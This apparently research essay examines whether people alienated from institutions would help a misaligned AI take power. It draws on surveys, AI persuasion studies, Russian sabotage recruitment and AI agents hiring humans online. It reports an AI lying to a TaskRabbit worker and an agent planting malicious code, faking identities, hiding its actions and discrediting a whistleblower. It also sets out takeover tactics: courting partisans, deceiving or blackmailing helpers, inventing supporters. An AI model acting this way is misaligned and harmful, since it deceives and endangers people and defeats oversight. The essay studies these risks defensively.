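Who would control the AI may help explain why these results differ. In the British and Japanese surveys, and in the OECD's, the government would mostly be using AI as its own tool, so people who distrust the government have good reason to distrust the tool. In *Ad Machina*, the AI would take a decision away from someone whom participants associated with their opponents, so distrust of that person is a reason to prefer the AI. When an AI would replace politicians altogether, the two effects may partly cancel out, which could be why trust made so little difference in Britain.

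A misaligned AI could benefit from the second effect by presenting itself as an alternative to hated leaders, but this partisan support may not last. The Americans in *Ad Machina* who preferred an algorithm to the other party's appointee liked it less when they thought the job belonged to their own party. Similarly, the Chinese elites who worked with Japan to get rid of Chiang Kai-shek expected to take over themselves. An AI that courted the losing side after every election would always find people to talk to, but most of them would want their own party back in power.

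Interest rates are also an unusually easy case because unelected experts already set them, using data that most voters never look at. Someone who would let an algorithm set rates may strongly object to one that decides whom to arrest. All of these studies also concern AI that somebody has lawfully put in charge, so they are better evidence of public support for an AI's authority than of people's willingness to help one secretly.

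### Wanting to burn it all down

Some people want to destroy the political order in the hope of gaining status from its collapse. The political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux call this the "need for chaos". They think it develops when people who care a great deal about status feel that society has marginalized them. They measure it by how strongly people agree with statements such as "I think society should be burned to the ground".

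In an early version of their research, from 2018, 24 percent of Americans agreed with that statement, and 40 percent agreed that when they thought about their political and social institutions, they couldn't help thinking "just let them all burn". Far fewer agreed with most of the statements on the scale. In later surveys in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, Arceneaux, Petersen and others found that some of the people who seemed to want chaos hoped to rebuild society, while others enjoyed destruction for its own sake.

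An AI that promised a better order might appeal to people who want to rebuild society. They are probably the closest match in any survey to the people in the threat model who help a misaligned AI out of conviction. People who simply enjoy destruction would be less reliable helpers, since an AI trying to take power needs power stations and chip factories to keep working.

The researchers who developed the scale tested it mainly against people's stated willingness to share hostile political rumours. In their 2023 article, which covers eight studies in the United States, the need for chaos strongly predicted this willingness, even after they accounted for party loyalty. But people who say they would share a rumour may not actually share it.

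Osmundsen, Petersen and colleagues came closer to testing conduct in 2021 by matching the survey answers of more than 2,300 American Twitter users to the news stories they had shared. They found some evidence that people spread false political news to disrupt society, but hatred of the opposing party explained it much better. Sharing a story takes a second and carries almost no risk. If a wish for disruption only modestly predicts even this, it is unlikely to predict well who would copy a company's secrets for an AI.

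### Why a direct question would fail

Polls asking people whether they would help an AI take power would be almost useless, because some participants in online surveys click at random or give absurd answers for fun. In a 2022 Pew Research Center test, 12 percent of adults under 30 in an online survey that anyone could join claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine.

Suppose a share $c$ of participants answer carelessly and half of those say yes. If the true share who would help is $t$, the survey will find

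$$q = (1-c)\,t + \frac{c}{2}$$

If 4 percent of survey participants answer yes or no at random, about 2 percent will say yes whatever their views. If 3 in 10,000 alienated people would really help a misaligned AI, 2.03 percent of them will say yes, and only about one in 70 of those will mean it. If the true rate among everyone else is 1 in 10,000, 2.01 percent will say yes. A threefold difference in willingness would therefore appear in the survey as a difference of only 0.02 percentage points.

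To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual level of statistical significance, a survey needs roughly this many people in each:

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\bigl[q_1(1-q_1)+q_0(1-q_0)\bigr]}{(q_1-q_0)^2}$$

Here $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the shares who say yes. In the example, $n$ is about 8.4 million. Even if everybody answered honestly, $n$ would be about 78,000, but people planning a serious crime have little reason to do so.

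Asking whether people would report a suspicious request would be much more practical. If 60 percent of people who trust the police would report one, compared with 50 percent of those who don't, a survey could detect the difference with fewer than 400 people in each group. Some respondents would overstate their willingness to report. Researchers could check this by sending harmless test requests to employees of a company that had agreed to take part and counting how many they reported.

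## Experiments on persuasion and compliance

Surveys record opinions people already hold. To find out whether an AI can change those opinions, or get people to do something wrong, researchers have to randomly choose which participants talk to it and compare them with the participants who don't.

### Changing political opinions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), adults in the UK discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Across 76,977 responses, the average version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained.

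The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the versions that made the most claims tended to make more false ones. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, and nearly 30 percent of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. The errors were probably a by-product, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

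Tailoring the arguments to each participant added less than half a point. This counts against a version of the threat model in which an AI exploits people's individual grievances. But the models had only each participant's opinions and some demographic details, and an assistant that had worked with someone for a year would have much more information.

Effects were smaller in an American presidential race, where people already had firm views. In 2024, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the candidate rose by 2 or 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that increase lasted a month, according to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). The chatbots' claims were mostly accurate, but those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false ones. Lin's team ran similar experiments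 before elections in Canada and Poland. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, about one in ten participants in those countries changed how they intended to vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States.

In both projects, people who initially disagreed with the AI changed their views the most. But opposing a candidate or policy differs from distrusting institutions, so this result is weak evidence of how alienated people would respond.

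Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, repeated the test with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and added human competitors. The AI systems beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, although the researchers had paid the debaters to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The advantage disappeared when the AI had to write at human speed and length. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied.

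Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the effect had kept fading as fast as in the first month of the 2025 trials, almost none would have remained after five months, so most of the loss probably comes early and a small part of the effect lasts. A single conversation would lastingly persuade few people. It is not known whether the effects of daily conversations add up, and the question is important for people who use an AI assistant at work.

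The researchers also checked whether 14 characteristics of the participants changed the AI's advantage over human persuaders. Only their initial opinion and their knowledge of the issue clearly did.

### Getting people to act

A misaligned AI would need its human collaborators to act, not just agree with it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

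How much a version of the AI changed people's opinions was almost uncorrelated with how many extra signatures it collected. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

This is the best experimental support for the threat model so far. If the result also holds for more serious acts, an AI could look for people who are already hostile to the state but have never acted on it, instead of having to turn contented citizens against their government. But the researchers grouped participants by their support for a petition, not by their trust in institutions. Signing a petition is also a normal way of taking part in politics, so someone who thinks the whole system is a sham might be less likely to sign one.

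The results for donations were similar. In the 2026 contest with human persuaders, Claude Opus 4.6 got people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

### Weakening and restoring trust

Most experiments on AI and institutional trust concern conspiracy theories, which usually accuse governments or other powerful groups of secret wrongdoing. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed such a theory and had GPT-4 Turbo argue against it for about eight minutes. Belief fell by about 20 percent. In the first of the two experiments, the only one with a follow-up, belief had not risen again two months later.

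People with little trust in institutions changed their minds less, as did people with little trust in AI. Every group studied still changed its views to some extent, with estimated reductions of 7 to 21 points. The people a government would most want to win back could therefore be persuaded, but less easily than others.

They seem to have responded to evidence rather than to the AI's reputation. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed features of the conversation one at a time. It made little difference to warn people that the AI would try to change their minds, or to replace the conversation with a single message. The effect shrank substantially only when the AI had to argue without facts or reasoning.

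Conversations with AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each of them an AI that argued for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 when it argued against it. Participants trusted AI more after either kind of conversation, and the increase was larger when the AI had promoted the theory. An AI might therefore be able to make people more suspicious of the authorities and less suspicious of itself in the same conversation.

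The researchers then tested four newer models with their normal safeguards. They asked participants to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they would be to share it. The table shows the results when the researchers told the models to argue for the theory.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | Change in belief, out of 100 | Change in share who would post in favour, percentage points |
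|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | +8.8 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | −20.8 |

None of the three increases in posting was statistically significant by the usual standard. People became more convinced in private but were reluctant to say so publicly, perhaps because they worried about their reputations. GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. After an AI corrected the false claims in another conversation, belief fell below its starting level.

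People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions, while frequent users were harder to persuade. Party, ideology and religion made no reliable difference.

Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, measured trust in elections, which bears more directly on alienation than belief in a government cover-up does. Just before the 2024 American election, they gave some of 5,432 registered voters AI-written rebuttals of fraud rumours before the voters read the rumours. The rebuttals reduced belief in the rumours, and this lasted until after the election. They also raised trust in elections at first, but there was no comparable gain afterwards, possibly because by then people's trust depended on whether their side had won.

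Those results combine voters of all kinds. *Dialogues on Democracy* describes two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who already believed claims of election fraud. Talking to an AI reduced their belief too, so people who distrusted elections could still be persuaded by evidence.

Governments and companies could also warn people before an AI talks to them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a short general warning made participants harder to persuade. In another American experiment, with 2,144 people, the strongest of several messages about bias in language models reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28 percent. Researchers delivered these warnings, and participants had no particular reason to doubt them, so a warning from a government that people despise might be much less effective.

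### Doing wrong when an AI asks

In a 2024 article, Margarita Leib, Nils Köbis and colleagues tested whether AI advice makes people dishonest. Participants rolled a die in private and could earn more by lying about the result. They lied more after reading advice that encouraged lying, while advice that encouraged honesty made no clear difference. AI-written advice was about as effective as advice from people, even when participants knew that an AI had written it.

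In a 2025 study by Köbis and colleagues, about 95 percent of participants were honest when they reported die rolls themselves, but only 12 to 16 percent were when they had a machine do the reporting and could give it a general goal anywhere between accuracy and profit. People may be more willing to benefit from a wrong if they don't have to ask for it explicitly. For example, an employee who would never falsify a safety report might tell an AI assistant to get the report approved by Friday without asking how it will do so.

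Neither project was designed to compare people who trusted their institutions with people who didn't. In a 2016 study that didn't involve AI, the economists Simon Gächter and Jonathan Schulz had more than 2,500 young people in 23 countries report die rolls. They found more lying in countries with more corruption, tax evasion and political fraud, though even there, most people who lied stretched the truth instead of claiming the maximum. Bad institutions may therefore make it easier for an AI to get small dishonest favours, but a comparison of countries can't rule out other causes.

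Some experiments have tested whether people obey orders, rather than whether they take advice. In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter tell participants to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. In 2023, Tomasz Grzyb, Konrad Maj and Dariusz Doliński reported a version in which a humanoid robot gave the orders. Ninety percent of participants pressed every switch, the same share as with a human experimenter, but only a few dozen people took part.

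Another 2023 article, by Lukas Lanz, Roman Briker and Fabiola Gerpott, reports contrary evidence. In four experiments, about 1,700 participants were less likely to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. People who tended to comply without dissent responded differently from others, but this tendency is a personality trait and doesn't measure trust in the state.

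The conflict may arise because the university setting gave the robot authority. When Milgram moved his experiment from Yale to a shabby office in another town, full obedience fell from 65 percent to 48 percent. If participants obey because they trust the institution behind the order, alienated people should be more likely to refuse. An AI that gave harmful orders through a respected employer or ministry might get more help where people saw institutions as legitimate.

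Working under an AI doesn't seem to make people more willing to be governed by one. In a field experiment that began in February 2023, researchers hired more than 1,500 American workers through an online marketplace for small jobs. They randomized whether an algorithm or a staff member appeared to assign each worker's task, and whether the worker got the better-paid task. Several days later, working under the algorithm had made no difference to workers' support for using AI in decisions such as granting parole or allocating food stamps, whether or not they had been given the better-paid task.

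Workers the algorithm had assigned were less satisfied and put in less effort, which would be a disadvantage for an AI that depended on human labour. The researchers asked about trust in institutions at the start, but they mainly compared kinds of employer rather than comparing trusting workers with distrustful ones. Only 15 percent of the workers had heard much about ChatGPT at the time, so people who now use AI every day might react differently.

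### From a small lie to a serious crime

A participant who lies about a die roll gains a little money, has no identifiable victim and can't get caught, whereas someone who copies an AI company's secrets risks prison, has to deceive colleagues and may have days to reconsider. People in a laboratory can also reasonably assume that the researchers won't let anyone come to harm. In the 2024 conspiracy experiments, a large fall in belief did not significantly reduce people's stated willingness to join a protest in support of the theory, although few had been willing to join one beforehand.

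It would be a mistake to conclude that persuasion can't produce serious crimes. Chatbots have encouraged a few real ones, and an average can conceal the small number of people who were already close to acting. Suppose that willingness to help a misaligned AI follows a bell curve, and that only people above a very high threshold would help. If a share $p$ would help before a conversation, and the conversation raises everyone's willingness by $\delta$ standard deviations, the share afterwards is

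$$p' = 1-\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(1-p)-\delta\bigr)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

In the second petition study, the AI raised support for the petitions by 0.15 standard deviations. A shift of that size would raise the invented rates used earlier from 3 to about 5.2 in 10,000 among alienated people, and from 1 to about 1.8 in 10,000 among everyone else. If 20 percent of a group of 10,000 people were alienated, the expected number of helpers would rise from 1.4 to about 2.5. Doubling the alienated share to 40 percent, without that shift, would raise the number only from 1.4 to 1.8.

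The calculation probably overstates what the AI could achieve. It assumes that a conversation can persuade people to commit a crime as easily as to sign a petition, but talking may not weaken their conscience or fear of prison at all. Even in the petition studies, changes in opinion did not predict action. The AI would also need to hold 10,000 long conversations without anyone reporting it. But if persuasion affects serious acts even slightly, an AI's skill at it could matter more than how many people were already alienated.

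### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have measured or varied people's alienation and then observed whether they helped an AI against an institution. Researchers could run one, within limits.

Researchers would first need an institution that they could make better or worse. Kelly's passage about politicians failed to lower trust, so a few paragraphs of text would probably not be enough. Researchers could instead pay people to work for some weeks in an online organisation with its own rules, officials and shared fund. They would randomly assign participants to officials who treated them fairly or to officials who ignored their complaints and broke the rules. Some weeks before the experiment, they would use a separate survey to measure how alienated participants already were from real institutions, so that participants didn't connect the questions with the experiment.

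Each participant would then receive a request from an AI or a person to break a rule at the organisation's expense. Only some requests would include payment. Some would disclose who was asking and why, which would help to separate convinced helpers from unwitting ones. The researchers would count how many people helped, refused, ignored the request or reported it.

If 18 percent of badly treated participants helped, compared with 12 percent of the rest, the survey formula given earlier implies that about 550 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. To show that bad treatment increases help for an AI in particular, researchers would need four groups of about 1,000 people each, assuming that bad treatment had no effect when a person asked.

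A few weeks of unfair treatment can't reproduce years of living under a failing government, and no ethics board would let researchers ask participants to commit a real crime. Researchers could still vary how much participants stood to lose by helping, say from a few pence to most of their pay. If badly treated people were twice as likely as others to help when it cost them almost nothing, but no more likely when it cost a lot, alienation would probably explain few serious crimes. If the ratio grew as the cost rose, the threat model would look considerably stronger.

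## Strangers hired online by states and by AI agents

Russian intelligence services have been hiring strangers to burn down warehouses in Europe since 2022. Their recruiters often work through messaging apps, offer money and hide who they are. An AI that needed people for physical work could recruit them the same way. These cases are the closest human precedent for how it might find helpers, and no ethics board would let researchers reproduce them in an experiment.

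### Arson for a few hundred euros

The fullest public count comes from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research foundation in the Netherlands, and GLOBSEC, a Slovak think tank. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) covers 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026 and 172 people who took part in them. Poland had the most incidents, with 31, followed by France with 20. About 95 percent of the perpetrators had no formal link to Russian intelligence.

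Money was the main motive. All but one of those who sympathised with the Kremlin also wanted to be paid. Most of those who travelled to another country for the job got only a few hundred euros. The German broadcaster DW, reporting on an earlier version of the count with 131 perpetrators, gives their average age as 30 and describes most of them as economically vulnerable Russian speakers from former Soviet states.

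| Recorded characteristic | People | Share of the 172 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal record | 44 | 26% |
| Clear support for the Kremlin | 26 | 15% |
| Aged 18 to 21 | 14 | 8% |
| Involved in hooliganism | 12 | 7% |
| Under 18 | 11 | 6% |
| Links to far-right extremism | 10 | 6% |

Some people belong to several of these groups. The largest group consists of people from former Soviet states, most commonly Ukrainians, who had settled in Europe. Most were in their thirties to fifties, and many were unemployed or in debt. ICCT gives no number for this group.

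Recruitment is much heavier in Ukraine itself. By mid-2025 the country's security service had arrested around 700 people in just over a year for spying, arson or bomb plots on Russia's behalf. About a quarter of them were under 18.

Some recruits already knew their recruiters. Some Ukrainian refugees heard from people they had known before the war who now worked for Russian military intelligence, and friends often brought in young recruits. About 90 percent of the people on ICCT's list acted with at least one other person. An AI would have no old friends to recruit, but the people it hired might recruit their own.

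It is hard to tell how often the recruits get caught. The authorities foiled 21 of the first 110 incidents on the list (19 percent), and the true share is probably higher because intelligence services don't announce every plot they stop. But the list also leaves out attacks that investigators couldn't confidently attribute to Russia. Germany alone recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, and its authorities rarely identify the culprits.

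The recruiters lose little when a recruit is arrested, because he may know them only as an anonymous account and they can replace him for a few hundred euros. A misaligned AI could be just as indifferent to what happens to the people it hires.

### Who knew, and who was alienated

All but one of the 26 Kremlin supporters knew they were working for Russian intelligence and did so out of conviction. ICCT gives no total for how many of the others knew, but young recruits often did not know who the real client was.

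Helpers motivated by conviction were disproportionately valuable to Russia. They often received several thousand euros, probably because they were willing to carry out more ambitious attacks, and some approached Russian intelligence themselves. Dylan Earl, a young British man, led a group that burned down a London warehouse holding equipment for Ukraine and was later sentenced to 17 years in prison.

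At most 48 people, or 28 percent, had some recorded sign of hostility to the political order, counting the Kremlin supporters, the hooligans and the far-right extremists. Some of the Kremlin supporters may not have been alienated, since a person with dual nationality may feel more Russian than German. People outside these groups may have been alienated without anyone recording it. The 44 with criminal records are harder to classify. ICCT groups criminals with hooligans and extremists as "anti-systemic milieus", but a criminal may have no opinion about the political order.

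Some people were useful to Russia because of their political hatred, even though they were not pro-Russian. In one case, after an arson attempt on a house failed, the recruiters offered a reward in a white supremacist chat group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the house. In Britain, Russian-backed channels posed as right-wing extremists and offered money for attacks on police vehicles. Anyone who accepted would have unwittingly helped Russia, just as the Pentagon analyst Gregg Bergersen unwittingly helped China. An AI could deceive alienated people in the same way.

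### Renting a human

In early 2023, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could acquire resources by itself. The model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The researchers had given the model a lot of help, including the suggestion to use TaskRabbit. The lie would probably have worked equally well whether or not the worker trusted the government.

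In February 2026, a website called RentAHuman opened so that AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) could hire people. Within two weeks it reported 539,000 registered workers. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February and found that the median pay was $25.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes an agent's listing for someone to meet "my human David" outside a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi. Another listing offered $90 for a robot shell design and included the line "I need a body." Others were for photographs of a glacier or phone calls to a public library. A few dozen were clearly dubious, such as requests to open online accounts in bulk or impersonate someone in job interviews.

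Mehta and Deshkumar traced 99 of the listings to software connections instead of the ordinary website. People can use these connections too, so this doesn't prove that an AI wrote the listings. But one account posted 20 of them with a median gap of 28 seconds. The site labelled nearly every poster as human, including those behind all 99 listings posted through software, so workers had no reliable way to tell who was hiring them.

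Very few of these listings seem to have led to paid work. They offered 12,049 places. The study gives two figures for the share that workers had filled, about 2 percent and less than 1 percent. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no places filled. One of the researchers applied for a task, completed it and sent proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid.

At the end of May, the site's users were still mostly people. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) found 779 genuine task listings, of which 404 had already been cancelled. Only 72 carried a label linking them to an agent or bot, and these came from 20 names. Three-quarters of the 72 involved a physical-world task, compared with 45 percent of listings labelled human, but YeckehZaare treats this difference as unconfirmed. Two rival sites were nearly empty.

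RentAHuman seems to have had plenty of willing workers and very few paid jobs. In February the median listing received 29 applications. Applying is easy and most of the tasks were harmless, so the number of applications is weak evidence of how many people would accept a harmful task. But an AI with money might be able to post a job and wait for applicants instead of searching for helpers.

Almost a third of the listings in YeckehZaare's sample asked workers to prove their identity. An AI that had collected this information could later use it to blackmail someone who had done a questionable errand.

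### When the hired person does not know

Krook, a legal researcher, asks who would be guilty if an AI agent organised a crime through people it had hired. He introduces three scenarios:

- A user gives an agent a lawful goal, such as making money, and the agent commits a crime to achieve it, for example by starting a pyramid scheme.
- Nobody can identify the user or establish what he wanted.
- A user tells a team of agents to commit a crime, and they divide the work among so many people and programs that responsibility is hard to trace.

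The hired workers' legal position depends on the innocent-agent principle, under which a person who unknowingly carries out a criminal act is not guilty, and the person who arranged it is guilty as if he had done it himself. In an old English case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder, but his wife, who did not know about the poison, was not. A worker who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking may not have this protection.

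Whoever plans a crime is normally guilty of it. If the planner is an AI acting against its user's wishes, there may be nobody to prosecute for planning it. The law doesn't treat an AI as a person who can commit a crime, the user didn't intend one, and the developer may not have foreseen it.

Krook then examines five scenarios, each with four possible defendants, and finds that the defendant would escape liability in 9 of the 20 combinations. This count makes the gap look larger than it is, because one of the four defendants is always the AI. The most serious cases are those in which every human involved could also escape liability, as might happen when the agent is misaligned and the workers knew nothing.

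Krook proposes strict liability for users and workers where a risk is common knowledge, so that prosecutors would not have to prove intent. This might make workers ask more questions before accepting a job, but it could also punish people who took a $25 job because they needed the money. It would also give workers who later realised what they had helped with more reason to keep quiet. An offer of leniency, like the one David Charney proposed for spies, would encourage them to come forward.

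### Supporters who do not exist

An AI that only needs to appear to have human support may not need to hire anyone. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered an AI faking such support. The institute had given several models a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access turned on and the developers' misuse filters turned off.

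According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the exercise in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept.

Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. The agent tried to hide what it had done and used a separate fake account to discredit Demir, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. One agent found collaborators among other AI agents, which discovered and used accounts it had left behind.

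Mythos 5 was trying to complete the exercise, not to gain power. In some runs, a mistake in the setup led it to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, but it also broke the rules in runs without this mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that the company considers the behaviour severe.

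The model may have thought the people it targeted were part of the simulation, but this is a weak excuse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the test in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets weren't real, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

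A misaligned AI could invent supporters to give itself political cover, as in the hypothetical case of the busy politician, where the constituents' emails all came from one AI. The invented supporters might also attract real ones. An AI that can do this has less need for alienated citizens to speak up for it, and outsiders would find it harder to tell how many people it has won over.

But a fake account can't enter a building or appear in person as a witness. Fake accounts also fail when someone checks the facts instead of counting supporters. Demir could check what the project's code would do by reading it, because the code was public. A politician who receives a thousand emails about an AI's legal rights has no equally simple test.

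### Poverty, policing and trust

People's willingness to help for pay seems to depend only weakly on whether they see their institutions as legitimate. Most of Russia's recruits needed money, and relatively few had a recorded political grievance. Fosse 107's *How Russia is using disposable agents from Ukraine to sabotage Europe* reports that a Royal United Services Institute study also found money to be a key motive. The study identified teenagers, migrants and older people who had served in the Soviet military as the most likely recruits.

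However, poverty has the same base-rate problem as disgruntlement does among spies: far more people are poor than take these jobs. More than four million Ukrainian refugees live in the EU. Even if all 172 people on ICCT's list had been among them, they would be fewer than one in 20,000. Being poor makes a few hundred euros more attractive, but nearly all poor people would presumably refuse to burn down a building for that amount.

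Comparing countries doesn't separate poverty from distrust either. Many recruits who travelled to carry out attacks came from Moldova, Serbia and Bulgaria, where incomes are lower than in most of the countries they attacked and many people distrust the state. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare people with similar incomes but different levels of trust who had all received an offer, but there seems to be no public record of the people who refused.

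A country's own legitimacy gives it limited protection against this kind of attack, because about half of the recruits didn't live in the country they targeted. If a Moldovan accepts money to start a fire in Poland, Poles' loyalty to their government makes little difference. An AI hiring online could also recruit wherever people were poorest or least afraid of the police.

ICCT thinks that support for Ukraine is the most important influence on where the attacks happen. Weak policing in the target country doesn't explain the pattern well, since the main targets include Germany and Britain, which have capable police forces. A bigger problem is that the recruiters are in Russia, where European police can't arrest them. An AI running on servers abroad could be similarly out of reach, though police could still find the people it hired.

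Legitimacy probably matters more for unwitting help, because someone who becomes suspicious has to decide whether to report it. Suppose a plan needs $k$ hired people, and each has an independent chance $r$ of noticing something wrong and telling the police. The chance that nobody does is

$$(1-r)^k$$

If $r$ is 10 percent, a plan involving five people has a 59 percent chance of going unreported. If distrust of the police halves $r$, that chance rises to 77 percent. With 20 people, the same drop in $r$ triples the chance, from 12 to 36 percent. These rates are invented, but they show why trust in the police could matter most against plans that involve many people. The police would also have to take the report seriously, and an officer may not care that a stranger paid someone $25 for a photograph.

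Hiring platforms may be better able to notice a pattern, since they can see many jobs at once. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules on 303 RentAHuman listings. The rules flagged 52, one of them wrongly. But the researchers had written the rules after studying the same listings, and a careful poster could evade them by rewording a request. Requiring platforms to verify who is paying would be harder to get around, and it would protect workers whether or not they trusted the police.

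## People who have taken an AI system's side

Most people who did jobs for Russian recruiters or for AI agents wanted money. A few people have acted for an AI system without pay, because they cared about it or thought it deserved better treatment. They are the closest real examples of the convinced helpers in the threat model, although there is no good evidence that any of these systems was trying to gain power.

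### The engineer who found LaMDA a lawyer

In the autumn of 2021 Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, began testing an unreleased chatbot called LaMDA for discriminatory and hateful language. *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022) describes how the conversations turned to religion and then to the chatbot's rights and personhood. Lemoine, who was also an ordained priest, said he had concluded as a priest, not as a scientist, that LaMDA was a person, and had then tried to prove it with experiments.

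Lemoine first took his claims to Google executives, sending them a document called "Is LaMDA Sentient?" in April 2022. It included a conversation in which the chatbot described a fear of being turned off. Two senior managers looked into his claims and dismissed them. Lemoine then spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he saw as Google's unethical conduct, and brought in a lawyer to represent LaMDA. He later said that LaMDA had asked for an attorney and that he had only made the introduction (Lodewick, 2022, *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*). SFist's *Google engineer claims AI chatbot has a soul gets put on leave* (2022) reports that he also gave a US senator's office documents that he said showed religious discrimination at Google.

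Google put him on paid leave in June for breaking its confidentiality policy. Just before he lost access to his account, he emailed 200 colleagues, saying that LaMDA was sentient and asking them to take care of it. Nobody replied, but a few may have sympathised silently. If each of the 200 had a 1 percent chance of replying, there was still a 13 percent chance that nobody would. Google fired him in July for violating its employment and data security policies, and called his claims "wholly unfounded", according to CNN (2022).

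Lemoine seems to have acted mainly out of affection and religious conviction. "I miss you," he wrote to LaMDA in a blog post that NPR (2022) quotes. He also distrusted his employer, and *LaMDA Comes Alive* mentions his complaint that Google had a pattern of treating its ethics researchers unfairly. But he took his grievances to Congress and a lawyer, which he would have had little reason to do if he had been alienated from the state.

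He was also hard to talk out of his belief. When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine explained that she had treated it like a robot, so it had told her what she wanted to hear, but it could also have been telling him what he wanted to hear.

Believing that an AI has feelings didn't make Lemoine want it to have more power. In a 2023 interview with Futurism, he still thought AI systems could suffer, and he objected to companies lobbying for rules on technology that regulators didn't yet know existed. But he was leaning towards putting human-like AI "on the shelf" for about 30 years, until people had sorted out human rights. He hoped people would eventually treat AI systems somewhat like dogs, which they own but also have duties towards.

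### The campaigns for GPT-4o

Lemoine acted almost alone, but GPT-4o had many supporters. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users protested on social media under the tag #keep4o, and some threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Within days the company restored the model for paying customers. Lopez (2025) writes in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* that many people in online communities devoted to AI personas grieved as if a friend or lover had died.

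In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT for a second time, now permanently. A petition to keep the model collected roughly 20,000 signatures, and supporters flooded a podcast's live chat while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was a guest. OpenAI removed the model on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though free users could not choose it. That share could still be hundreds of thousands of people, in which case most of the model's daily users did not sign the petition.

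Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed 1,482 posts from the first campaign. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o, while others felt attached to it as a companion. OpenAI took away their choice, which helped turn private complaints into a protest about users' rights. Users were angry with OpenAI, and some of that anger would have disappeared if the company had given them notice. The posts are not evidence that they distrusted their governments.

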